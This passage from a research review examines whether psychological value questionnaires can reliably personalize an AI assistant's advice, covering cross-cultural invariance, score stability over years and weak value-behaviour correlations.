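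*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* also collected mixed evidence. The 21-item version reached metric invariance across China, Germany and Russia, and partial scalar invariance for every higher-order group except openness to change. The 40-item version reached only partial metric invariance across 14 countries. The review therefore recommends the shorter questionnaire, but the two results come from different sets of countries, and the longer one did better in the direct comparison between Germany and Poland.

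The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a much weaker record. In a study of 27 countries, the five-foundation statistical model failed to converge, and another study that included Iran and the United States did not support invariance. A revised version from 2023 reached scalar invariance across 19 countries for all its scales except purity. The revised version is the better choice for a developer who wants to compare users' moral priorities across countries.

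None of these tests directly shows how far off an individual's score is likely to be, but the differences between countries give a rough idea. According to the review, country accounted for only 4% of the variance in people's PVQ-21 scores across 19 countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites a range of 2% to 12%. With a standard deviation of 0.9, a typical country's average would be about 0.18 points from the overall average at 4%, and about 0.31 points at 12%. These figures include both real differences and bias, so the bias could be much larger only if real differences happened to cancel it out.

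This is fairly reassuring, since random error in one person's score is larger than either figure. But some values vary more than others. For tradition, the average centered score was below −0.94 in a quarter of the 49 groups and above −0.33 in another quarter. For personal security, the corresponding figures were 0.22 and 0.37, so comparing users' scores across countries requires more care for tradition than for personal security.

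### The dispute over non-invariance

Some prominent survey researchers think invariance tests are given too much weight. Their dispute with the methodologists began over World Values Survey measures, such as an index of "emancipative values", which covers support for individual freedom and equal opportunity. Such indices tend to fail the tests badly. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls an attempt to test a related index across countries, in which the index was so non-invariant that the models did not converge.

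Welzel and Inglehart (2015) defend these measures in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argue that an index's country averages can be strongly linked to other features of countries even when its items are entirely unrelated among individuals, and that researchers should judge the index by these external links. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a reply to Rudnev, Welzel (2016) complains that scholars who insist on internal coherence throw out measures with meaningful and powerful links to what those measures should predict.

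Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that non-invariance doesn't prove that people in different countries understand the questions differently. When a country's average is close to either end of a rating scale, the answers crowd together and the items can't correlate as strongly. If half the people in a country agree with each of two yes-or-no questions, the answers can correlate perfectly. If 95% of people in another country agree with the first and 70% with the second, the correlation can't exceed .35, because at least a quarter of them must say yes to the first and no to the second. The items can therefore look less closely related in the second country even if people in both countries understand the questions in the same way. Welzel and colleagues also report that non-invariance makes no real difference to how the emancipative values index relates to other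 variables.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject this on three grounds.

The first disagreement is about how an index relates to its items. In a reflective measure, an underlying value causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In a formative measure, the items together define the concept, as income and education might define social status, and they need not correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat value measures as formative. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical justification for this and ignores how hard formative measures are to validate.

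Their second objection is that statistical models for ordered answers already account for crowding. These models assume a continuous opinion behind each answer and estimate where people switch from one option to the next. In the yes-or-no example, such a model could find a strong relation between the underlying opinions even though the answers correlate at .35.

Third, they argue that external links can't replace invariance tests, because comparing those links across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in a separate reply, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. For example, if everyone in a country scores 0.6 points too high on a value, its correlations with age, income or voting within that country don't change, so a researcher could confirm every expected correlation without noticing the error.

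Welzel's group answered both replies in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). They argue that non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact of groups having different averages on scales with fixed endpoints, and they say they have proved this mathematically as well as illustrated it with data. They conclude that when group averages differ widely, the standard tests cannot settle whether a measure is equivalent across groups.

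For personalization, the defence of country averages is no help at all, because an assistant advises one person at a time.

The arithmetic argument is more relevant. It applies somewhat to the PVQ studies, because the Bayesian analysis of eight countries and the comparison of 49 groups both treated the six answers as points on a continuous scale. But crowding probably explains only part of the PVQ's failures. It should weaken the relations between items and therefore change the loadings, which were mostly consistent across groups. Crowding would also need large differences between countries' averages to cause these failures, and for most of Schwartz's values the differences are modest. In half of the 49 groups, for example, the average centered score for stimulation was between −0.29 and 0.01.

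The cause also matters less to a user than to a sociologist. If an item's intercept is higher in the user's country, her score will be too high compared with scores from other countries, whether because of translation, a local norm or the shape of the scale. This makes the third objection from Meuleman and colleagues the most important one for personalization. A developer who checks only that stimulation scores predict a taste for risky advice in every country would miss a constant shift, and might wrongly conclude that the scores are comparable.

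Treating the scores as formative would avoid part of the problem, since a stimulation score would then only summarize three answers. But values were used because they should apply to questions the user has never answered. An assistant has much less reason to expect a summary of three answers to apply to new questions than a measure of something underlying those answers.

### When an assistant needs invariance

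Whether an assistant needs comparable scores depends on how it turns them into advice. Suppose it gives each possible response a number:

appeal of a response = sum over all values of (weight of the value × how well the response serves it)

The developer could use a shared mapping, one rule that converts every user's scores into weights. The simplest rule would set each weight equal to the centered score. In the earlier example, this would make the weight for stimulation 0.19 too high for everyone in country B. A language model given a user's profile in its prompt is also a shared mapping, because the same model processes everyone's scores.

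Alternatively, the assistant could learn a separate mapping for each user by estimating the weights from that user's reactions to earlier responses. If the woman keeps preferring cautious advice, security gets a large weight, whatever she scored on the questionnaire. The assistant never compares her 5 on security with a 5 from another country, so it doesn't need cross-cultural invariance, and a difference in intercepts does no harm.

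A questionnaire adds little if the mapping from scores to preferences is learned entirely separately for each user. One user's scores are a fixed list of numbers, and a developer can only learn what they imply by comparing the preferences of people with different scores. The main advantage of a questionnaire is that an assistant can use it before the user has reacted to anything, but at that stage the assistant has to rely on a rule learned from other people. A developer can start with this shared rule and gradually give the user's own reactions more influence, but the early advice will still contain any cultural bias in the user's scores.

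Shared rules differ in how much invariance they need. A rule that counts any stimulation score above 4.5 as high needs equal intercepts. So does a rule that compares two of a user's scores, unless both scores are shifted by the same amount. A rule that has a separate starting point for each country and assumes only that one extra point on stimulation means the same everywhere needs only equal loadings. The evidence for the PVQ supports this last kind of rule much better than the other two.

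The simplest way to give each country its own starting point is to subtract the national average from each user's score. This removes differences in intercepts, but also real differences between countries. The loss is usually small, since both kinds of difference together account for only a few per cent of the variance. Choosing which average to subtract is a bigger practical problem. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* notes that national and ethnic cultures overlap for the majority population but often not for minorities. A user who grew up in Hanoi, lives in Berlin and answers in English has no obvious comparison group, and subtracting the German average might make her scores less accurate.

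A separate mapping also needs one kind of invariance, because it assumes that the user's own answers keep the same meaning over time.

### One value, different acts

Even when scores are perfectly comparable, an assistant can't tell from them which actions a user associates with a value. Two people may care equally about protecting the environment, but one thinks of recycling and the other of saving water. Hanel and colleagues call these concrete examples instantiations. They cite research finding that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less strongly. The two were slightly *negatively* related in Turkey, but positively related in most other European countries. An assistant that inferred a Turkish user's views on gender roles from her equality score could easily get them backwards.

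In their first study, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values matter. The study covered 23 values, and each participant wrote about four. British participants, for example, often just wrote "recycling" for the value of protecting the environment. The typical examples differed between the countries in several meaningful ways, but they also varied a great deal within each country.

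The study probably overstates how much typical examples generally differ between countries, because Hanel and colleagues chose values for which they expected cultural differences. Only about 30 to 40 people per country wrote about each value. The Brazilian answers were also roughly twice as long as the others, and the researchers found some of the Indian answers hard to interpret.

A second study, with 677 participants, found that people could match examples to the values they came from, even when only people in another country had come up with the example. So people in the three countries seem to understand the values in much the same way, but different examples come to mind first. This should help an assistant that explains its reasoning. If it tells the man with the job offer that keeping his current post would serve his wish for security, he will probably see the connection, even if security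 makes him think first of living near his parents, and he can then correct the assistant.

An assistant that silently ranks responses gives him no such chance. It must judge how well each response serves each value, and a developer would normally use one method for all users. That method might count a permanent contract as security because most of the people who labelled its training examples did. The assistant could then learn how much the man values security entirely from his own choices and still recommend the wrong job.

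## How stable one person's value scores are over time

The woman with the job offer may have filled in the questionnaire three years before she asks about the job. If she filled it in again today, she would probably get different scores. Some of the difference would come from changes in her values, which make the old profile obsolete, and some from error in her answers on both days, which makes any profile unreliable, even a new one.

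### Three kinds of stability

Mean change is the change in a group's average score on a value. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores on one value at two times. It is high for security, for example, if the people who cared most about security in the first survey still care most in the second. Profile stability is the correlation between one person's ordering of all the values at two times.

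Scores can be stable by one measure and not by another. Suppose that over ten years everyone's stimulation score falls by half a point and everyone's security score rises by half a point. Rank-order stability is perfect, because nobody's rank has changed. But a user who used to score 0.6 points higher on stimulation than on security now scores 0.4 points lower, so her stored profile has the two values in the wrong order. Averages can also stay the same while half the population moves up and the other half moves down by the same amount.

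Profile stability matters most for an assistant that weighs one user's values against each other. Rank-order stability matters more if the assistant compares users, for example by treating those who score in the top fifth on stimulation as adventurous. Developers can infer little about any individual from mean change, but they could correct for it without asking the user anything.

### Twelve years in the Netherlands

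*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 members of a Dutch internet panel through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The panel used the older Rokeach Value Survey rather than the PVQ. In the Rokeach survey, people rate the importance of words and phrases such as "family security" and "an exciting life". The researchers grouped these items into nine of Schwartz's ten original values, leaving out tradition, and centered the scores. Stimulation and power had only one item each.

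Rank-order correlations averaged .53 between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, and .44 over the full 12 years. Profile stability over 12 years had a mean of .61 and a median of .70, and a quarter of participants were below .47. A correlation of .70 means roughly 9 of the 36 pairs of values switched places.

| Generation | Participants | Average age in 2008 | Average rank-order correlation, 2008–2020 | Average profile stability, 2008–2020 |
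|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 285 | 68 | .40 | .62 |
| Baby boomers | 865 | 54 | .47 | .64 |
| Generation X | 343 | 37 | .43 | .56 |
| Millennials | 106 | 21 | .34 | .48 |

The profile correlations overstate how stable a person's values are, because most people order their values in a similar way. In this panel, most people ranked benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' profiles would resemble each other. In the published figures, the average scores of the nine values have a variance of 0.28, and individuals deviate from those averages with a variance of about 0.5, including error. Two strangers' profiles should therefore correlate at roughly 0.28 / 0.78, or .36. The correlation of .61 between a person's own profiles is clearly higher, but .36 is the fair baseline for judging it.

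The sample probably also makes values look more stable than they are in the general population. Leijen and colleagues included only people who had answered all seven surveys, 24% of those who answered the first. These people were about four years older on average than the original panel.

Average scores changed most among Millennials. According to the fitted trends, a Millennial woman without higher education would score about 0.55 points lower on stimulation and about 0.36 points higher on security after 12 years, on a seven-point scale. That is a relative shift of about 0.9 points towards security, compared with about 0.35 for a baby boomer.

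A developer could adjust stored profiles for such trends, but the estimated trends depend on how the data are analyzed. Leijen and colleagues found no change in hedonism in any generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu grouped the items differently in their analysis of 10,860 people from the same panel and found that hedonism rose slightly over time (*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, 2024).

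The PVQ itself may give more stable scores. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) reports on 270 people in their twenties who took it three times, four years apart. Rank-order correlations averaged .69 over the first interval and .77 over the second, about twice the Millennials' figure, although the intervals were only a third as long. For three quarters of the participants, profile stability exceeded .45 over the first interval and .61 over the second. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* found medium to high rank-order stability over three years among 465 high-school students, using the revised questionnaire for the 19 values. Both samples are small, but the results suggest that the Dutch figures are lower partly because the instrument was weaker.

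### Two German panels

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analyzed two longer studies. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathizers from 1999, when they were about 28, to 2017. The participants rated ten value words, such as "success" and "social order". The other used data from 1990 to 2016 on 7,833 people of similar birth years in a representative household panel, who answered questions about life goals such as having children or succeeding at work. For both studies, the researchers combined the answers into the four higher-order groups of values.

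Correlations between consecutive surveys ranged from .48 to .69 among the activists and from .32 to .72 in the household panel. In both studies, conservation became more important with age and self-enhancement less important. The activists' average conservation score rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale over 18 years. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered, whereas in the general population it fell and levelled off.

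Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood, which is well supported for average scores. They report that differences between people account for 55% to 58% of the variance in the activists' scores and 45% to 50% in the household panel, and they attribute the rest to change within individuals. But the rest also includes measurement error. When they gave each person a separate trend over time, these trends accounted for only about 3% to 6% of the variance among the activists. In the household panel, they accounted for about 5%, or 10% for conservation.

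### How much is noise and how much is change

A simple model can separate the two. Suppose the scores have the same reliability in every survey, and the correlation between people's true scores falls by the same factor each year. Then

correlation after t years = reliability × s^t

where s is the yearly stability of the true scores. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation was .532 after one year and .441 after twelve. Dividing the second by the first gives s¹¹ = .829, so s is about .983. The reliability is then .532 / .983, or about .54.

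The model also predicts the correlations that were not used to fit it, and it comes close:

| Years between surveys | Predicted correlation | Observed correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .532 (fitted) | .532, .549 |
| 2 | .523 | .529, .541 |
| 3 | .514 | .525, .525 |
| 12 | .441 (fitted) | .441 |

Most of the difference between people's earlier and later value scores is noise in their answers, which lowers the correlation from the start. After 12 years the correlation is .44, or .56 below a perfect 1. Noise accounts for .46 of that gap and real change for .10. Without noise, the scores would still correlate at about .81 after 12 years. If real change explained the whole drop to .532 in the first year and continued at that rate, the correlation would be practically zero by year 12.

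Smallenbroek and Stanciu provide a partly independent check, because they used more of the panel and a different method. Stable differences between people accounted for 45% to 59% of the variance in their scores, which fits a reliability of around .54. Individual trends over time accounted for only 1% to 2%. Most of the variation within individuals, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe as value change, is evidently not part of a lasting trend.

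The model assumes that errors are independent from one survey to the next and that everyone drifts at the same rate, which is only roughly true. With the same reliability, the Millennials' correlation of .34 implies a yearly stability of about .96. Their true scores would then correlate at only .63 after 12 years, although this estimate is based on just 106 people.

"Noise" here covers anything that has gone by the next survey, including careless answers and passing moods, but also a few months in which someone really did care more about her career. There is some evidence that such phases matter. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier studies in which scores correlated at .75 after six weeks and .56 after one or two years. Drift of 2% a year would explain only .02 or .03 of that drop. The studies used different samples, so the comparison is loose, but part of the noise in the model may be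 real change that later reverses.

Sociologists have a similar dispute about attitudes, beliefs and habits as well as values. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that short studies miss lasting changes, which show up in long-running panels after events such as starting a family. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, think the more useful question is how much people change. They analyzed 609 survey questions from five countries and separated lasting change from stable differences and temporary fluctuation. Lasting change was common but usually small. They also note that people in Lersch's analysis changed by an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. The two sides disagree more about how to describe the changes than about their size.

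### Highly ranked values are more stable

An average correlation can hide differences between a person's strong and weak priorities. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* examined 2,875 Australian adults who did the same best-worst task twice, two years apart. The researchers calculated quantile correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores are related around a given point in their distribution. At the 80th percentile, the result mainly reflects people who care about a value more than most people do.

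The ordinary correlation averaged .55 across 20 values. At the 80th percentile the average was .77, and at the 20th it was only about .35. The contrast was especially large for power over resources:

| Value | Ordinary correlation | At the 20th percentile | At the 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over resources | .57 | .25 | .92 |
| Tradition | .66 | .37 | .90 |
| Stimulation | .58 | .27 | .79 |
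| Personal security | .46 | .29 | .58 |
| Societal security | .47 | .45 | .50 |
| Caring | .51 | .50 | .50 |

One explanation is that people act on their important values, which strengthens those values further. Another is that people answer carefully only about the few values they care about, so their other scores contain more measurement error. The researchers doubt the second explanation because stability should then drop sharply just below the top of the importance scale, but for most values it declined steadily. They also expect a best-worst task to produce the most error in the middle of the scale, where they found no dip in stability. These arguments are reasonable, but repeating the study with rating scales would be a better test.

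The result is a reason to store a user's top few values instead of the whole profile. If the woman chose stimulation far more often than most people do, she probably still will in two years. An assistant loses little by ignoring the middle of her ranking, because people tend to reorder their middle values within minutes.

However, the percentiles compare people with one another, so someone at the 80th percentile on power may still rank it below most of her other values. The pattern was also weak or absent for caring, dependability and the two kinds of security, which were the most important values in the sample and so will top many users' profiles. The researchers suggest that social norms push everyone to act on these values, so caring about them more than others do makes less difference. An assistant should therefore be more confident in an unusual top priority, such as power or tradition,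 than in a common one.

### Life events

A new job, a child or a war might change someone's values faster than the averages suggest. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, an intervention or simply a period of time. They expressed each change in standard deviations:

| Event | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
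|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | – | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Regional economic change | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| War or terrorism | – | 0.94 | – | – |
| Time alone | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Every number is positive, although Schwartz's theory predicts that opposed values move in opposite directions. The figures therefore make more sense as sizes of change than as increases, so an assistant cannot use them to decide which way to adjust a profile after an event.

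As the last row shows, time alone was associated with changes at least as large as those after emigration, and mostly larger than those after education. So these studies give little reason to think that either event changes values more than the same number of ordinary years would. War and economic upheaval may be different, but the estimate for war comes from three samples and the one for economic change from two. The results also varied enormously between studies, too much for a single overall effect in Pop and David's view.

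Small average effects don't rule out large changes in individuals. One new parent may become more cautious and another more ambitious, and neither change would be visible in the average. But a single retest would rarely reveal such a change. With the reliability and standard deviation used earlier for the PVQ, a person's score has to change by about 1.5 points before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation, and an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is less than 0.3 points.

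### Different answers to the same choice

People are also inconsistent when they make concrete choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the years of life the patient would gain, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated twice in every session, with the order of features and position of patients shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

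Participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who flipped a coin each time would do so about 35% of the time, so 20% is a lot. Participants were least consistent when several features favoured each patient, which is the kind of choice users are most likely to want advice on.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. Some people relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Others kept roughly the same weights but wavered on individual cases. A third group, 153 people, answered inconsistently and also changed their weights considerably. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most consistent one.

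If a person's choices change, an AI system could follow the earlier ones, the later ones, an average or none of them. Keswani and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on why the choices changed. People who came to rely on a single feature may have been tired, which would make their earlier choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what they really thought, which would favor the later ones. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

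The study lasted only days, so it cannot show how fast values drift, and its participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients. But the results make it less likely that the noise in value scores is only a defect of questionnaires, since people also waver when deciding a specific case.

### When to measure again

If noise outweighs drift, a developer should not simply replace an old profile with a new one. The Dutch estimates make it possible to calculate how closely a score would correlate with the user's true current score, and how much weight the old score should get when the assistant combines it with a new one:

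| Age of the stored score | Stored score alone | New score alone | Both combined | Best weight for the stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | .72 | .74 | .83 | 49% |
| 5 years | .68 | .74 | .82 | 44% |
| 12 years | .60 | .74 | .80 | 37% |

Replacing a five-year-old score with a new one improves accuracy from .68 to .74, but combining the two raises it to .82. Even a 12-year-old score should get more than a third of the weight in the combination. With a more reliable questionnaire (.75), the old score's share would be lower, at 38% for a five-year-old score and 29% for a 12-year-old one.

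The best time for a second questionnaire is therefore perhaps a few weeks after the first, when the user has forgotten her answers and is in a different mood. After that, an update every few years should be enough for most adults. Users in their early twenties need more frequent updates, and the weight given to their old scores should fall faster.

A major life event is a good reason to ask the user about her values again, but not to assume that they have changed. If they have changed sharply, combining her old and new scores works badly because the old answers no longer describe her. Two sets of scores usually can't show whether such a change has happened, but she may well know. If she has had a child since she signed up, the assistant could ask whether security matters more to her now, and why.

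The assistant could also ask her how much she values security and novelty when she brings up the job. Her answer would be current, but it might reflect a bad week at work, and she may live with the decision for years. If her answer conflicts with her stored profile, the assistant can tell her so and let her decide which describes her better.

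## How well self-reported values predict behaviour

A user's value scores can be precise, comparable and up to date but still predict her behaviour poorly. If the woman with the job offer puts stimulation first, a developer would like to assume that she tries new things more readily than most people. Psychologists have tested such assumptions for more than twenty years by correlating people's value scores with how often they do certain things.

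In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) asked whether all ten original values relate to common, recurring behaviours. For each value, they chose in advance behaviours that should mainly express it. Later studies of this kind use items such as taking risks for the thrill of it (stimulation), celebrating religious holidays (tradition) or avoiding dark streets at night (personal security). Participants report how often they do each thing, and in some studies their partners or friends also report on them.

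Each set of behaviours correlated most strongly with its intended value, but some values predicted behaviour much better than others. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to behaviour; hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately; and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence related only marginally. The woman's dilemma involves stimulation and security, so her stimulation score is probably a better clue to her behaviour than her security score.

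Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms hide the influence of some values. Most people keep their promises to friends because others expect it, so someone who cares little about benevolence may behave much like someone who cares a great deal. Hardly anyone feels obliged to take up a risky sport, so personal values have more room to influence that choice.

### What a correlation of .3 means for one person

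Most correlations between values and behaviour are weak to moderate. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reviewed earlier studies of moral values and specific acts and found no significant correlations above the range of .2 to .3. A correlation of .3 means that a value accounts for 9% of the variance in a behaviour.

Suppose the woman scores higher on stimulation than 90% of users, and stimulation correlates at .3 with how readily people take up new things. If both are normally distributed, the best guess is that she takes up new things more readily than about 65% of people. But the 95% range around this guess runs from the 7th percentile to the 99th, which excludes almost nothing. Her chances of being above the median, or among the most adventurous tenth, depend on the correlation as follows:

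| Correlation between value and behaviour | Chance that she is above the median | Chance that she is in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| .07 | 54% | 12% |
| .15 | 58% | 14% |
| .30 | 66% | 17% |
| .50 | 77% | 23% |

Even if value scores correlated with behaviour at .5, which would be high for this field, a user with a high score would still be more likely to fall outside the top tenth for that behaviour than in it. An assistant could reasonably use these odds to decide which of two suggestions to mention first, but not to conclude that the user would enjoy leaving a permanent job.

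### Ordinary acts

Bardi and Schwartz picked behaviours to match the values, which favoured finding a link between them. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, used a list of 209 everyday acts that another researcher had compiled without Schwartz's values in mind. The list includes washing dishes, going to a casino and reading poetry. In Poland, 703 people reported how often they had done each act in the past year and filled in the 57-item PVQ about two weeks later. The researchers centred the value scores and controlled for age and gender.

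Most of the correlations were weak, even for acts that seem to express a value directly:

| Act | Value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Listened to a religious programme | Tradition | .37 |
| Bought a book | Self-direction in thought | .32 |
| Changed a habit to have less impact on the environment | Protection of nature | .25 |
| Tried something completely new | Stimulation | .17 |
| Worked on a retirement plan | Personal security | .07 |
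| Donated money to charity | Concern for all people | .05 |

The figure for retirement planning is low partly because the participants were about 30 on average. Still, it is discouraging for a developer who wants to use the woman's security score to infer how much her pension matters to her. Planning for retirement correlated more strongly with valuing conformity to rules (.14) than with valuing personal security.

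Values correlate more strongly with a sum of several acts than with a single act, because chance influences on each act partly cancel out. If ten acts each correlate at .15 with a value and at .2 with one another, their sum correlates with the value at about .28. Skimina and colleagues summed the ten acts that correlated most strongly with each value, reverse-scoring those that correlated negatively. The sums correlated with their values at .25 to .45, with an average of .32.

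That average is too high, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the ten acts and to calculate the correlation. In a sample of 703, the best ten of 209 irrelevant acts would each correlate with a value at about .09 by chance. If those acts were unrelated to one another, their sum would correlate with the value at about .28. Many acts on the list are related, such as drinking and partying, so chance probably contributed less. But the sums for face and tolerance reached only .25, which is weak evidence of a real link. The results for tradition and self-direction in thought (.45 each) are much harder to explain by chance.

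Skimina and colleagues found clear patterns for only four of the 19 values, which were self-direction in thought, stimulation, tradition and protection of nature. Nine values, including achievement, personal security and both kinds of benevolence, had no noticeable pattern. People may still act on those nine values in ways the study missed, since its list of behaviours included almost nothing about work, study, cooperation or conflict, where people have the most opportunity to act on achievement or benevolence.

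Asking about a whole year also relies on memory. In a second study, Skimina and colleagues sent 374 people seven prompts a day for a week. Each time, participants wrote down what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and rated how important nine goals, such as avoiding danger or helping people they cared about, had been to them during that activity. The researchers then looked for the activities in which each goal mattered most.

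Experience sampling avoids most of the memory problem, but this study compared activities with the importance of a value at that moment, and did not use participants' general value scores to predict what they would do. Someone who seldom thinks about security might still rate avoiding danger as very important while crossing a busy road. The study shows which activities people associate with a value, which could help an assistant recognize when a value is relevant, but it doesn't show whether a profile from last year predicts a user's current behaviour.

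### Partners, games and specific moral acts

In *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021) note that values correlate more closely with self-reported behaviour than with actual behaviour or other people's reports of it. They attribute the difference to people's wish to appear consistent, since values are part of their identity.

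Partner reports can partly correct for bias in self-reported behaviour. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) collected values from 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States, who also rated their own behaviour and that of a partner. Statistical analysis distinguished 19 kinds of behaviour, one for each value, in both the self-ratings and the partner ratings. So the distinctions between the values appear in what other people observe as well as in how people describe themselves. But a partner doesn't see everything, and may also be influenced by what the person claims to value. Correlations between values and behaviour are therefore lower with partner reports both because some bias is removed and because some information is lost.

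Games in which people divide money or points let researchers observe choices directly. Nezlek (2024), in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, had 1,655 American students choose nine times how to divide points between themselves and an unknown person. For example, a student could take 500 points and give the other person 500, or take 550 and give 300. Students who consistently took the other person's gains into account scored higher on benevolence, universalism and conformity. Those who mainly sought points for themselves, or tried to get more than the other person, scored higher on hedonism, achievement and power.

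Schwartz's theory predicts this pattern, which also appeared in several smaller studies that Nezlek reviews. But in a sample this large, even a small difference between group averages can be statistically reliable. Nezlek also had to leave out 226 students, about 12% of the original sample, because their choices were too inconsistent to classify, and an assistant would have users like this too.

In *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*, Heilman and Kusev (2020) gave 63 Romanian adults the 57-item PVQ and then a series of choices about dividing hypothetical money. Generosity correlated with self-transcendence at .26 and did not correlate significantly with any of the other three higher-order value groups. With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .02 to .48. Participants also gave up no real money by being generous.

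The weakest results come from specific moral acts outside the laboratory. Van den Berg and colleagues used moral questionnaires instead of the PVQ and asked Dutch participants what they had actually done. In a panel of 2,320 people, those who gave more weight to care and fairness were not significantly more likely to volunteer for humanitarian, environmental or religious organizations, and did not provide significantly more informal care.

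The study examined compliance with the Dutch COVID-19 rules in spring 2020 in a second sample of 1,396 people. The strongest link was between fairness and social distancing, with a standardized effect of .15 (comparable to a correlation, but adjusted for the other variables). Adding four moral values to age, gender and education explained at most another 2.7% of the variance in compliance.

The results suggest that the link between values and behaviour weakens as the behaviour becomes more specific. Sums of acts typically correlate with a value at about .3, single acts often at .2 or less, and some morally relevant acts hardly at all. However, the studies also differ in their values, questionnaires and countries, which makes them hard to compare directly. The effect of measuring behaviour without self-reports is harder to judge. Heilman and Kusev's correlation is about as high as those for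 self-reported behaviour, but it is too imprecise to be conclusive, and van den Berg and colleagues found very weak links even with self-reports.

### Why the link is weak

Van den Berg and colleagues argue that a general value has to pass through four stages before it affects what someone does. The person must notice that the value is relevant, judge which action it favours, decide to follow that judgement and then carry it out. If each stage succeeded 80% of the time, the person would act on the value only about 41% of the time. The stages often overlap in practice, but the model explains how someone can sincerely hold a value and rarely act on it.

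It also implies that narrower values should predict better, because they leave less to interpretation. Van den Berg and colleagues tested this on meat consumption among 2,379 people. General items about care and fairness had an effect of .07 on eating meat substitutes. Items about animals, such as whether society has a moral obligation to promote their welfare, had an effect of .23. But the same items had an effect of only −.07 on how often people ate chicken, so a closer match between value and act does not guarantee a strong link.

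The comparison is also somewhat unfair to general values. The general items mostly concern how people treat other people, and someone can care deeply about human suffering without thinking much about hens. The animal items come close to what Schwartz calls attitudes. An assistant that used such items would better predict choices about meat substitutes, but it would need a new set for every topic and so lose the generality that makes a value profile attractive.

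Circumstances limit what people can do, whatever they value. In the experience-sampling study, participants said that other people or circumstances had imposed 31% of their activities. A person who loves novelty still spends much of the week doing what her employer wants. Over time, she might be able to choose a life that better suits her values, but there is little evidence for this. In *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, Kesberg and Keller (2018) asked 238 Americans and Germans to reconstruct their day. People who valued power reported more situations involving deception, and those who valued benevolence or universalism reported fewer. Overall, though, Kesberg and Keller found no clear pattern linking values to the situations people experience.

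Social norms could explain why stimulation predicts behaviour better than benevolence does, but the wider evidence is mixed. Myyry and colleagues cite several studies in which people who valued conformity were less likely to act on their other values. They also cite a study that found a stronger link between values and empathy among men than among women, for whom empathy is part of the traditional gender role. Both findings make sense if social expectations reduce the influence of personal values. But Myyry and colleagues also cite a later study of value trade-offs that found no support for the idea that normative pressure weakens the link between values and behaviour. Norms may matter in some settings, but a developer should not assume that a benevolence score would predict behaviour well where norms are weaker.

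Most acts also involve more than one value, but a complete profile may not predict behaviour much better than a single score. In the Polish study, getting drunk correlated at .26 with hedonism and at −.19 with conformity to rules. If those two values were unrelated to each other, using both would raise the correlation only from .26 to .32. The real gain is probably smaller because the two values tend to oppose each other, so their scores contain some of the same information.

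Acts that different people perform for opposite reasons are harder to predict. Skimina and colleagues cite earlier work on such "value-ambivalent" behaviour. One person might take the job at the young company for the novelty, and another because she thinks the city will cut her post and wants to leave before it does. Across many people, the positive links with stimulation and security could then cancel out the negative ones, even though every individual acted on her values. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that values played no part, but it does mean that an assistant can't predict the act from the scores alone.

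Measurement error lowers every one of these correlations. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the value score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

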